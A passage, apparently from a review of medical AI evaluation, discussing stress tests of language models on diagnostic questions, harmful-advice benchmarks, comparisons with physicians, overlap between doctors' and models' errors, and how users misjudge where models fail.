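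**Reordering the options.** If a model has memorized that the answer to a published question is B, it should get the question wrong when the answer moves to E. Without images, reordering lowered GPT-5's score from 66 correct answers to 56, still far above the 35 expected from guessing, so memorized positions explain at most a small part of its success. With images, reordering raised its score by eight questions. The team took this as a sign that the model relied more on the picture once the text was less helpful, but with only 175 questions, changes of this size could also be chance.

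When the team replaced wrong answers with other plausible diseases, GPT-5's score without images fell from 37.7% to 33.1% with one replaced, 29.2% with two, 24.3% with three and 20.0%, exactly chance, with all four. Its advantage had therefore depended on the original list of options. GPT-5 may have memorised the questions, since only the list distinguishes one "What is the diagnosis?" from another, or it may have learned how quiz writers generally choose options. The test doesn't show which explanation is right.

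With images, the same replacements raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%. The new wrong answers were apparently easier to rule out from the images, so the model was getting some information from them. The increase also shows how much a score depends on which wrong answers are offered.

In another version, the team replaced one wrong option with "unknown", the only defensible choice without an image. GPT-5 chose the original diagnosis more often than before, 42.9% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 45.7% of the time. Apparently they treated "unknown" as one more option to eliminate. In all three examples the team printed, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini named a disease even though "unknown" was available, so the strict prompt does not fully explain their guessing.

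**Swapping the image.** The team replaced the original picture with one of a different disease from the list of options, so the correct answer changed. The question and the options stayed the same. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and that of the other recent models fell by 24 to 34 percentage points. The table shows these results alongside those for missing images. Its last two columns use a different selection of NEJM questions from the other three.

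| Model | With image | No image | No image, all wrong options replaced | Original image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 20.0% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 17.1% | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 20.0% | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 2.3% | 36.7% | 41.7% |

The team concluded that the models rely on learned associations between a question's picture and its answer. That is probably part of the explanation, but the printed examples suggest it isn't all of it. In the nine swaps they include, GPT-5 followed the new picture five times, went back to the original answer twice, and twice chose a third disease that matched neither picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results split the same way. A model that picks a third disease has either misread the new picture or been given a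 poor one, rather than fallen back on a memorised answer.

The replacement images may well have been harder to read. NEJM chooses its quiz pictures because they show a disease clearly, whereas the team found the replacements with Google's image search and checked by hand that each one matched its label. Doctors might also do worse on them, and without their scores we can't tell how much of the 32-point fall is specific to GPT-5. Still, replacing the image comes closer to ordinary medical practice than the other alterations do, because patients with the same complaint have different scans and the model has to distinguish between them.

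Finally, the team asked the models to think step by step and read some of their explanations. Some described things that were not in the picture but still reached the right answer. In others, the model misread the picture at the start, and each later step reinforced the mistake, much as Kelly and colleagues later found. On the NEJM questions and a set of radiology questions, step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini. The team did not count how often an explanation was false, so the examples show only that an explanation that sounds right is not enough reason for a doctor to approve an answer.

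The team also combined the first five tests into a robustness score from 0 to 1, which measures how little the alterations disturb a model. Calculated from the published figures, the score is about 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.83 for GPT-5, yet GPT-5 diagnosed more of the swapped pictures correctly. A model that guessed at random would score close to 1, since no alteration could make it any worse. It would therefore be a mistake for a hospital to choose a model by robustness alone, as it would be to choose by accuracy alone.

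GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on all five question benchmarks in the study, but when the two drafted reports on chest X-rays, GPT-4o did slightly better on all five measures of report quality. A group of specialist models did better still, led by MedVersa, which was trained on medical images.

### Removing the right answer

The Microsoft tests mostly concern pictures, but a small change can also make a model answer a purely written question incorrectly. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each altered question and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. In one, the right answer had been "Reassurance". A doctor who has worked out that the patient needs only reassurance should see that it is not listed and choose "None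 of the other answers".

| Model | Original questions correct (of 68) | Altered questions correct (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same score on the original MedQA questions, so those scores could not have shown which model would do worse on the altered ones. DeepSeek-R1 lost six correct answers on the altered questions, and Gemini lost 23.

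Bedi and colleagues argue that a model which really reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine has not changed. This is too strict, because the task has changed. On the original question, a candidate only has to find the best option, but to choose "None of the other answers" the candidate must be confident that every other option is wrong. Medical exams also train people to pick the best answer available, and a model that had correctly thought of reassurance might then settle for the closest option. No doctors took the altered test, so we don't know how many would do the same.

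The result is worrying whatever the explanation, because a doctor may well ask a model to choose among three diagnoses that are all wrong. Accuracy fell least for the two models trained specifically for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. With 68 questions, the sizes of the drops are uncertain, and the true drop for DeepSeek-R1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

A related test uses pairs of clinical notes that differ by one sentence. One note contains a medical error, such as naming the wrong bacterium, and the other is correct. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) showed 15 models one note at a time and asked whether it contained an error. They counted a pair as correct only if the model flagged the note with the error and cleared the other.

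The usual score for this task is F1, which combines the share of errors a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. On 100 pairs of notes, a model that flags every note catches all 100 errors, and half of its 200 warnings are right, so its F1 is 0.67. Flagging notes by coin toss gives an F1 of 0.50. F1 therefore ranks the model above the coin toss, even though the model gets both notes right in none of the pairs and the coin toss does so in about 25.

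Of the 15 models, 13 did worse than chance on pairs, though their F1 scores looked moderate. They often quoted the sentence that contained the error, but then flagged the corrected sentence in the other note as an error too. They could find the relevant sentence but couldn't tell which version was right. The bias could also change with the language, so a model that passed nearly everything in one language might flag nearly everything in another. These models were fairly small, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the results don't carry over directly to the leading ones. But hospitals have a reason to use models of this size, because they can run them on their own computers and keep patients' records on site.

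### Failures that cluster

Even a model that scores close to 100% can have its few failures concentrated in one area. *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots*, by the physician Yesil (2026), summarises a study published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in late 2026. The study tested models on questions that parents might ask about a child's eyesight or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers screened ten families of models and kept the best four, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two clinicians judged each answer without knowing which model had written it, and a third settled disagreements.

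In 477 of 480 answers to standard questions, the models recommended the correct course of care. Eight answers had a serious safety failure. Only three answers recommended the wrong course, so at least five of the unsafe ones recommended the right course and would have passed a test of the recommended course alone. For instance, a model could correctly send a family to a specialist but also agree with the parents' own plan to change the child's medication.

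All eight failures came from two groups of prompts. More complex scenarios led to 13 safety failures in 360 answers, again from only two underlying scenarios. Nine of the 13 were among the 120 answers to prompts the researchers designed to invite a risky reply.

Clustered failures are easier to work around once someone has found the clusters. If a model goes wrong when parents propose to change a dose, a clinic can route those conversations to a nurse and let the model handle the rest. But clustering also means that 480 answers provide less evidence than 480 independent answers would. Asking the same question many times shows how reliably a model handles that question, but not how many other questions would lead to a dangerous answer. According to Yesil, the failures fell into too few groups for the researchers to say which of the four models was safest.

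Other tests have found that failures are concentrated where they do the most harm. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases in 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each one under 16 different conditions, for 960 answers. The product did best on cases of moderate urgency. It underrated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within days.

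A model can also go wrong because of how sure the user sounds. *When conviction outpaces evidence* used invented conversations in which adults wondered whether they had ADHD. In half of them, the user gradually supplied more clinical evidence. In the rest, the user grew more convinced without adding any. Three models went beyond what the evidence supported in 9.6% of their answers when the evidence grew and in 22.2% when only the conviction did. A doctor may also give way to an insistent patient, but this test shows what triggers the failure in the models, so a hospital could check the conversations in which patients sound convinced.

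Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, automated the search for failures with a program that rewrites a medical case until the model under test makes a mistake. It may add a distracting story, a misleading suggestion or a measurement that no living patient could have. For 192 open-ended cases, doctors had specified what an answer must do or avoid, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and the program targeted the items that the model had first got right. All the models they tested were fragile. In tests of fairness, wording that invited a biased judgement changed 81% of the recommendations.

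These percentages come from a program that keeps trying until a model fails, so they include failures that patients would rarely encounter and are not error rates for ordinary use. The search identifies weak points, but someone still has to measure how often real patients encounter them.

### The objection that the tested models are out of date

Developers have usually replaced a language model by the time a journal publishes a study of it. The newest models that Bedi and colleagues tested came out in early 2025, and GPT-5 came out that summer. Someone using GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 in December 2026 can fairly say that these percentages describe older models.

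There is good evidence that newer models are more robust. When questions were altered, the reasoning models went from right to wrong on far fewer of them than older models did. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* gave Japan's national medical exam to GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all four scored above 95%. They still scored lower on questions with pictures, but the drop was much smaller than for earlier models. Few people would have expected the result of 477 correct recommendations out of 480 from the models of 2024.

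Some faults have not faded in the same way. When the image was missing, GPT-4o usually declined to answer, while the newer and more capable GPT-5 did worse by guessing. In the study by Asadi and colleagues, the leading models of late 2025 still often described missing pictures. On the Japanese exam, one of the main remaining errors was confusing left and right on X-rays and CT scans. Medical students learn in their first weeks that a scan shows the patient's right side on the viewer's left, and a surgeon who confuses the two may operate on the healthy side.

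Other recent work also finds that models do worse with images than with text. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ten models on low back pain. They answered 88.4% of written questions correctly but scored poorly when diagnosing from images alone. The paper describes the image test as exploratory, so it is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is. The newer models that Kelly and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

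Clinics also do not always use the newest model. TechTarget reported in June 2026 that general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2 had outperformed two specialised clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on several medical benchmarks (*General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*). A doctor who chooses a product because it is made for medicine may therefore get a less capable model than the one a patient uses on their phone.

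The objection invalidates the old numbers, but not the reason for testing. Nobody appears to have published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 on the six Microsoft tests or the test with the correct option removed. These models may now decline to answer when a scan is missing and adjust their answers to a swapped picture nearly every time. But if they do well, it may be partly because the altered questions have been public since 2025 and could be in their training data. A convincing repeat would therefore need new questions and pictures.

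A test would also need many kinds of case. Suppose one kind in 200 leads a model to give dangerous advice. A test with 60 kinds has about a 74% chance of including none of these, even if it repeats each case a hundred times. As models improve, tests need more varied cases to find the remaining failures.

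## Doctors and medical models compared on the same cases

Few of these stress tests included doctors, so most don't show whether a doctor would have made the same mistakes. A radiologist may also miss the faint tumour that a model overlooks. To find out, researchers have to give doctors and models the same cases and compare their answers case by case. Many studies use the same cases but report only an average for each group, which shows which group is more accurate but not whether they fail on the same cases.

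### Microsoft's diagnostic system and generalist physicians

One of the widest gaps between such averages comes from the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which Microsoft described in *Science* in October 2026. Existing medical models typically examine all of a patient's symptoms, test results and scans at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO starts with very little information and selects what to gather next.

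The 2025 preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) describes a harness in which one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second picks the tests that would best tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth vetoes expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

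The Microsoft team tested it on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which they turned into interactive exercises. The player, a doctor or an AI system, starts with two or three sentences about the patient, for example that a 52-year-old man is in hospital in Argentina with a fever and too little oxygen in his blood. A separate language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it specifically. If the player orders a test that the patient's real doctors never ran, this model generates a plausible result, because in pilot runs the reply "Not Available" had hinted to players that they were on the wrong track. Doctors reviewed 508 of this model's replies and found none that gave the diagnosis away. Another model compares the player's final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the patient's treatment would hardly change.

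The *Science* paper added 325 emergency department records. The scores below come from ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 journal cases | 83.2% | 36.1% with reference materials, 22% without |
| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

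The preprint reported a best score of 85.5% for the system and 20% for 21 doctors. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that those doctors had worked without textbooks or colleagues, which doctors normally have. They had a point, since reference materials raised the doctors' score by 14 points in the published version, but the system still scored 47 points higher. The doctors still worked alone, and the comparison did not include the specialists to whom a hospital would normally send such puzzling patients.

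Much of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 solved 78.6% of the cases without the harness and spent $7,850 per case on tests and visits. With the harness, it solved 79.9% for $2,397 per case, or 85.5% for $7,184. The doctors spent $2,963 per case. The harness mostly saved money with o3, but it raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies.

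The exercise is easier than a clinic in some ways. A real patient forgets things, and two doctors may feel the same abdomen and disagree, whereas the second language model has a complete file and always gives a clear answer. The journal cases, the newest from 2025, could also be in the training data of any model trained since then. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent ones partly for that reason. Journals choose instructive cases, so a system that is quick to suspect rare diseases has an advantage on them that it would lose with patients who have ordinary complaints. The emergency cases are more typical, and the system's lead on them is smaller but still large.

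These results don't show that patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and doctors will assess them independently, but EconoTimes gives no start date. Researchers at the same hospital have already tested an OpenAI model on real emergency records, giving it only what the doctors had known at the time. The model outperformed two experienced physicians, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives the scores as 67% for the model and 55% for the physicians, counting answers that were close to correct. The 12-point gap is much narrower than Microsoft's, but the evidence is closer to ordinary practice.

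Microsoft announced its result under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Whether or not the system deserves the name, it missed 51 of the 304 journal cases and 64 of the 325 emergency cases. The averages don't show whether doctors would have solved the cases it missed. If they would have solved most of them, a hospital should have a doctor check the system's diagnoses, but if they would have solved none, the check would waste the doctor's time.

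### Harmful advice in real consultations

A correct diagnosis can still come with dangerous advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured that danger directly, using 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. The cases were chosen from 16,399 written consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. Each case had a list of things a doctor might do, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, with 4,249 options across all the cases. Three doctors, most of them specialists, rated how much harm it would do to take each option or to leave it out. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

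They then tested 31 language models, most of them released within the previous year.

| | Cases with at least one severe error | Severe errors in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on each measure | about 9% | 11.8 |
| Worst model on each measure | 22.2% | 40.1 |
| Reassuring every patient and doing nothing else | about 29% | 29 |

The last row is a useful comparison because a patient who gets no advice can also come to harm. Doing nothing would put more patients at risk of severe harm than the worst model. But the worst models had a higher total number of severe errors than doing nothing, because they made several in the same case.

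Errors of omission, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up 76.6% of the models' severe errors. The paper's abstract applies that figure to errors in general, but omissions made up only 50.2% of all harmful errors, including mild ones. The higher figure also depends partly on which options the models could choose from. When Wu and colleagues had a program choose options at random, 63.9% of its severe errors were omissions. Omissions therefore made up a larger share of the models' severe errors than chance would predict, but only by 12.7 percentage points.

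Omissions are hard to catch because a doctor reviewing a model's advice can see a dangerous drug on the page, but has to think of a missing test unprompted. Wu and colleagues point out that omissions are also the main source of serious errors in human medicine.

The safest models were moderately cautious. Models that avoided debatable steps tended to omit necessary ones too, while models that recommended nearly everything did harm by recommending too much. When the researchers told GPT-5, a restrained model, to maximise benefit while minimising harm, its advice became safer. The same instruction made Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a lot, less safe. A hospital that added one standard warning to every model's instructions could therefore make one safer and another less safe.

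Ordinary benchmarks predicted safety only moderately. The safety score, in which a single severe error reduces a case to zero, had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Each accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety between models. A buyer who knew only those two scores would choose better than at random but could still pick a fairly dangerous model. Safety had no significant correlation with ARC-AGI or with MedQA, the licensing questions on which GPT-5 did well, though a sample of 31 models could miss a modest correlation. This is some of the most direct evidence that capability and failure need to be measured separately.

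Wu and colleagues also gave 30 of the cases to ten specialists in internal medicine, who could search the web and medical references but not use AI. The best model beat the doctors by 9.7 percentage points on safety, and the doctors beat the weakest model by 19.2. The average model recommended every important step more often than the doctors did. The models had two advantages in this comparison. Primary care doctors had sent these questions to specialists because they needed help, so a generalist was bound to find them hard. The list of options was also based on suggestions from eight language models, which may have left out sensible steps that only a doctor would think of.

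Having a second and third model revise the first one's advice also helped. The best chains of three models scored 8.0 points higher on safety than the best single models. Chains that mixed models from different companies did better than chains that used one model throughout, which fits the earlier finding that models from the same developer tend to share mistakes.

The newest model in the study was Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, so the percentages are a year old. The benchmark has a public leaderboard that accepts new models, and a hospital choosing a model now should start there.

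### Final diagnoses and lists of possibilities

Before making a final diagnosis, a doctor draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the patient's symptoms. For sudden chest pain, it would include a heart attack, a clot in the lung and a tear in the aorta. In April 2026, Arya Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, published a study of 21 models. The models named the final diagnosis very accurately but were much worse at producing differential diagnoses. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes the score the researchers devised, which covers five areas of clinical reasoning, including differential diagnosis and the choice of tests.

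The score is the area of a five-cornered shape. Each area of reasoning has its own axis running out from the centre, and a better result pushes that corner outwards. If the axes are evenly spaced and the results a to e run from 0 to 1, the area as a share of the largest possible is

score = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) / 5

Because the formula multiplies neighbouring results, it gives lower numbers than an average would. A model with 0.9 in every area scores 0.81. A model with 0.9 in four areas and 0.2 in differential diagnosis scores 0.56, almost exactly the same as a model with 0.75 in all five, so a hospital could not tell from the total which one has a serious weakness. The score also depends on the order of the axes. With two results of 0.2 and three of 0.9, it is 0.40 if the weak areas are neighbours and 0.31 if they are not. The results for each area are therefore more informative than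 the overall score.

A low result for lists also needs careful interpretation, because a list is harder to get right than a single diagnosis. Suppose five diseases belong on a list and a model has an independent 90% chance of including each. If the marker requires complete lists, the model will fail about 41% of the time. The model also has to write the list early, when it knows less about the patient. Doctors face the same two difficulties, so only a comparison with their lists for the same cases could show whether the low result is due to the models or the task.

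The weakness matters either way. When doctors ask for help, the diagnosis usually isn't obvious yet, and a model that leaves a torn aorta off its list of possible diagnoses at that point is dangerous, even if it would recognise one from the scan.

### Errors with familiar names

Some researchers describe models' mistakes in terms that medical teachers use for trainees. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases. The models had to request information one item at a time, over three rounds from the first appointment to the choice of long-term treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%.

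Models that obtained more of the available information did better, with a correlation of 0.69. But they obtained about 57% of it in each of the first two rounds and only 26% in the third, where the genetic results that should decide the treatment became available. Several models asked for one or two items and then gave their answer. Braitsch and colleagues found three main faults:

- *search satisficing*, or ending the search once a plausible answer turns up;
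- *premature closure*, or settling on a diagnosis before checking it;
- *anchoring*, or sticking to a first impression.

All three faults are well known in inexperienced doctors, and Braitsch and colleagues call the resemblance striking. If the resemblance holds, it is evidence against the idea that medical models fail in ways humans don't. It would also be good news for supervisors, who have long practice in spotting these faults.

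The evidence for the resemblance is weaker than the labels make it seem. It comes from earlier research into how doctors reason. The researchers assigned the labels by reading the models' written reasoning, and they identified errors in only 89 of 1,008 evaluations. Most of the reasoning, 91%, met a standard for good clinical reasoning, even when the answer was wrong.

The test also became stricter as it went on, which makes anchoring hard to measure. In 323 attempts a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and in 212 of them the last one was too. Those 212 attempts may reflect anchoring, the stricter requirements, or both. Of the 307 attempts that began with a fully correct diagnosis, 156 also ended without one, mostly because the last round required the exact subtype of the disease. In one case the models showed no anchoring, correctly changing their diagnosis when a bone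 marrow disorder had turned into leukaemia, but still lost marks for leaving out parts of the formal classification.

Other studies have tested for biases more directly. Braitsch and colleagues cite work by Schmidgall and colleagues, who found that cognitive biases lowered the diagnostic accuracy of medical models, some families of models more than others. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a simulation in which a language model anchored much as clinicians do. They also mention that models may absorb such biases from the human-written medical text they learn from.

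Their main point, however, is that doctors and models can make the same kind of error on different patients. A doctor may anchor because she is tired, or because she has seen a disease recently and thinks of it too readily. A model may anchor because of what the prompt contains and in what order. Suppose a doctor has treated three people with flu this morning and mistakes the fourth patient's meningitis for flu. A model reading only the fourth patient's record hasn't seen the other three, and may get the case right. The next day the model may get another patient wrong because the record opens with the words "possible flu", while the doctor, who has examined him, is not misled. Both have anchored, but on different patients, so each could have caught the other's mistake.

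The different causes also need different remedies. Braitsch and colleagues suggest that models may have stopped asking for information partly because language models do worse in long conversations and tend to lose track of facts in the middle of a long text. By the last round, a case record could exceed 10,000 tokens, the fragments of words a model reads. A shorter summary of the record might fix this problem, whereas a trainee who stops too early needs to learn to doubt the first answer that fits.

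### Cases that doctors and models both miss

The strongest evidence that doctors and models fail on the same cases comes from *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026), which compared their answers case by case. The researchers wrote 150 fictional primary care cases in Polish and had eight doctors (five specialists and three trainees) and five AI systems question a simulated patient. The AI systems were Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Doctorina, a medical product built around language models. Most of the researchers work for A.I. Doctor Medical Assist, the company behind Doctorina.

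Doctorina's first-choice diagnosis matched the reference answer in 82.0% of cases, compared with 66.7% to 78.7% for the other AI systems and 57.0% for the doctors. Doctorina's first place warrants some caution, given who ran the study. The overlap in errors is less suspect because it doesn't help sell the product.

All five AI systems were wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those every doctor who saw the case was wrong too. If the eight had been ordinary cases for the doctors, we would expect every doctor to be wrong in only about three. A clinic that relied on doctors to correct the errors all five systems made would have corrected one of the eight.

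The cases are few and unusual. Only one or two doctors saw each case, and a larger group might have solved more. A case that nobody solves may also have a questionable reference answer, especially if the patient is invented. Selecting cases that all five systems missed is bound to pick out the hardest. Doctorina missed 27 cases, and at least one other AI system solved 19 of them. The doctors may have done far better on those 19 than on the other eight.

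The cases that are hard for doctors may differ somewhat from those that are hard for Doctorina. Between the simplest cases and the most complex, the doctors' accuracy fell from 63.9% to 36.7%, while Doctorina's fell only from 83.5% to 80.0%. But the most complex group had just 15 cases, and the results are also compatible with an equal decline.

The AI systems' errors overlapped heavily. If the errors had been independent, we would expect all five systems to miss the same case about once in a thousand cases, but they all missed eight of 150. Error consistency, the measure of shared mistakes used earlier for image recognition, can be calculated from the published counts. It is 0.39 between Doctorina and Kimi K3 and 0.35 between Doctorina and Claude Opus 5. When Nkansah and colleagues ran Doctorina a second time on the same cases, its consistency with its own first run was only 0.52. Another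 company's model therefore shared a large part of the error pattern that Doctorina repeated between runs.

Again, a correct diagnosis did not guarantee good care. In 23 cases Doctorina's diagnosis was correct but reviewers rated its tests or treatment as less than good, and in 14 its diagnosis was wrong but they rated its tests and treatment as good. A hospital that measured overlap only in diagnoses would miss the testing and treatment errors in the 23 cases.

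Engineers had already met the same problem in software. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of one program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had explained the year before that such failures coincide because some inputs are hard for any program, whatever its design. The same seems to hold for mammograms, where lesions that are difficult for radiologists also tend to be difficult for AI.

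Other evidence suggests that doctors and models still tend to make different errors. Zöller and colleagues compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases in 2025, and Amoei and colleagues report that errors differed more between people and models than among models. On that evidence, a doctor is a better second reader for a model than another model is, although doctors and models get some of the same cases wrong.

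### Measuring the overlap in each hospital

Overlap depends on the task, the patients, the doctors and the version of the model, so Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to measure its own. The doctor first records a diagnosis and a plan without seeing the model's answer. A fixed version of the model then gets the same information, and reviewers mark both answers against a standard set in advance. Amoei and colleagues illustrate the method with invented results for 1,000 cases.

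| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 845 | 60 |
| Doctor wrong | 80 | 15 |

The doctors make 95 errors and the model makes 75. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% of the 1,000 cases, or about seven. They are both wrong in 15, about twice as many, so the hospital can't assume that one will catch the other's mistakes as often as it would if their errors were independent.

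Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if joint failures exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. This seems too strict. In the example, the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the doctors get wrong. A fully independent model with the same accuracy would be right in about 88. A difference of eight patients in a thousand is a good reason to look for a better model, but hardly a reason to go without one. It would matter much more if all 15 shared errors involved heart attacks, and Amoei and colleagues sensibly propose a separate, tighter limit for errors that could cause serious harm.

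The rule is also hard to apply. Its proposers calculate that a doctor and a model whose errors were independent would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000, because smaller samples leave too much uncertainty. Few hospitals can have experts settle the right answer in 20,000 cases, let alone repeat the work whenever the developer updates the model. A smaller audit would still be worth doing, because reading the 15 shared failures might show that most involve the same disease or kind of patient, and the hospital could then send those patients to a specialist.

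Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a table comparing unaided doctors with a fixed language model on its own cases. For now, a hospital has to estimate the overlap from studies of other patients.

Even a good estimate holds only while the doctor and the model work separately. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a later analysis of 58 cases compared a model's answers before and after it saw a doctor's list of possible diagnoses. The model's list contained all the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered first and 48% when it answered second. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore get the model's answer before showing it the doctor's.

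## What people expect of medical AI and what happens when they use it

A doctor who gets the model's answer first still has to decide what to do with it, which depends partly on what the doctor expects of the model. Beliefs about intelligence could distort those expectations. In theory, it is a mistake to expect a model to fail like a clever person or like a simple tool, but only experiments can show whether people make that mistake.

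Wrong expectations don't always lead to harm, and harm has other causes too, each needing a different remedy. When someone gets bad care after consulting a model, the model may have erred, the user may have failed to notice the error, or the two may have communicated badly, so that the model never got an important fact or the user never took in good advice.

### Guessing where a model will fail

Nobody can try a model on every question, so people try it on a few and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, from law exams to tracking football players who swap positions.

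For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate of whether the other would be answered correctly. When people did revise their estimates, they were consistent enough for a small language model to predict the changes. A wrong answer tended to change more minds than a right one, and failure on an easy question lowered people's expectations for hard ones. Generalizing this way is reasonable when judging a person, but it works less well for a model. Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, solved one problem about players swapping positions and failed another that was worded almost identically. People who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other problem right.

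A better model can even produce worse results if people misjudge it. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. After trying both, a user gives the first model only arithmetic, but decides that the second is good at mathematics in general and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem. The first model gets everything right, and the second gets a third of its problems wrong.

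Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored each answer as

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the chance of success that a person would give it, as predicted from the survey, and α is the weight on wrong answers. An α of 1 describes a user who relies on the model when success seems more likely than not, and an α of 99 describes one who wants to be 99% sure. The team averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4 came first of the eight models when α was 1 and last when it was 99, and the team concluded that larger models can induce false confidence.

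At the strict setting, however, the scores ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a small model that could answer far fewer questions. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. People therefore gave every model roughly a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it went on to fail, and GPT-4's failures were no easier to foresee than those of less capable models.

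In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's. The paper also describes work by Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people expect a language model to struggle with whatever humans find hard. People could expect this without having a view on whether the model is intelligent, because human difficulty is the only guide they have.

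If people expect the tasks that are hard for them to be hard for a model too, a failure on an easy task should make them less willing to use it than a failure on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults. Each participant saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on either the simplest or the most complex one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

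The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 when they were on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Bids fell as errors increased, but by less than the tool's record justified. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, which may explain why even those who saw only one error bid low.

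An average bid measures only how much people want to use a tool, not whether they use it on the right tasks. Someone who has seen the tool fail on simple diagrams should bid less to use it on simple ones and more to use it on complex ones.

### Calling a system intelligent

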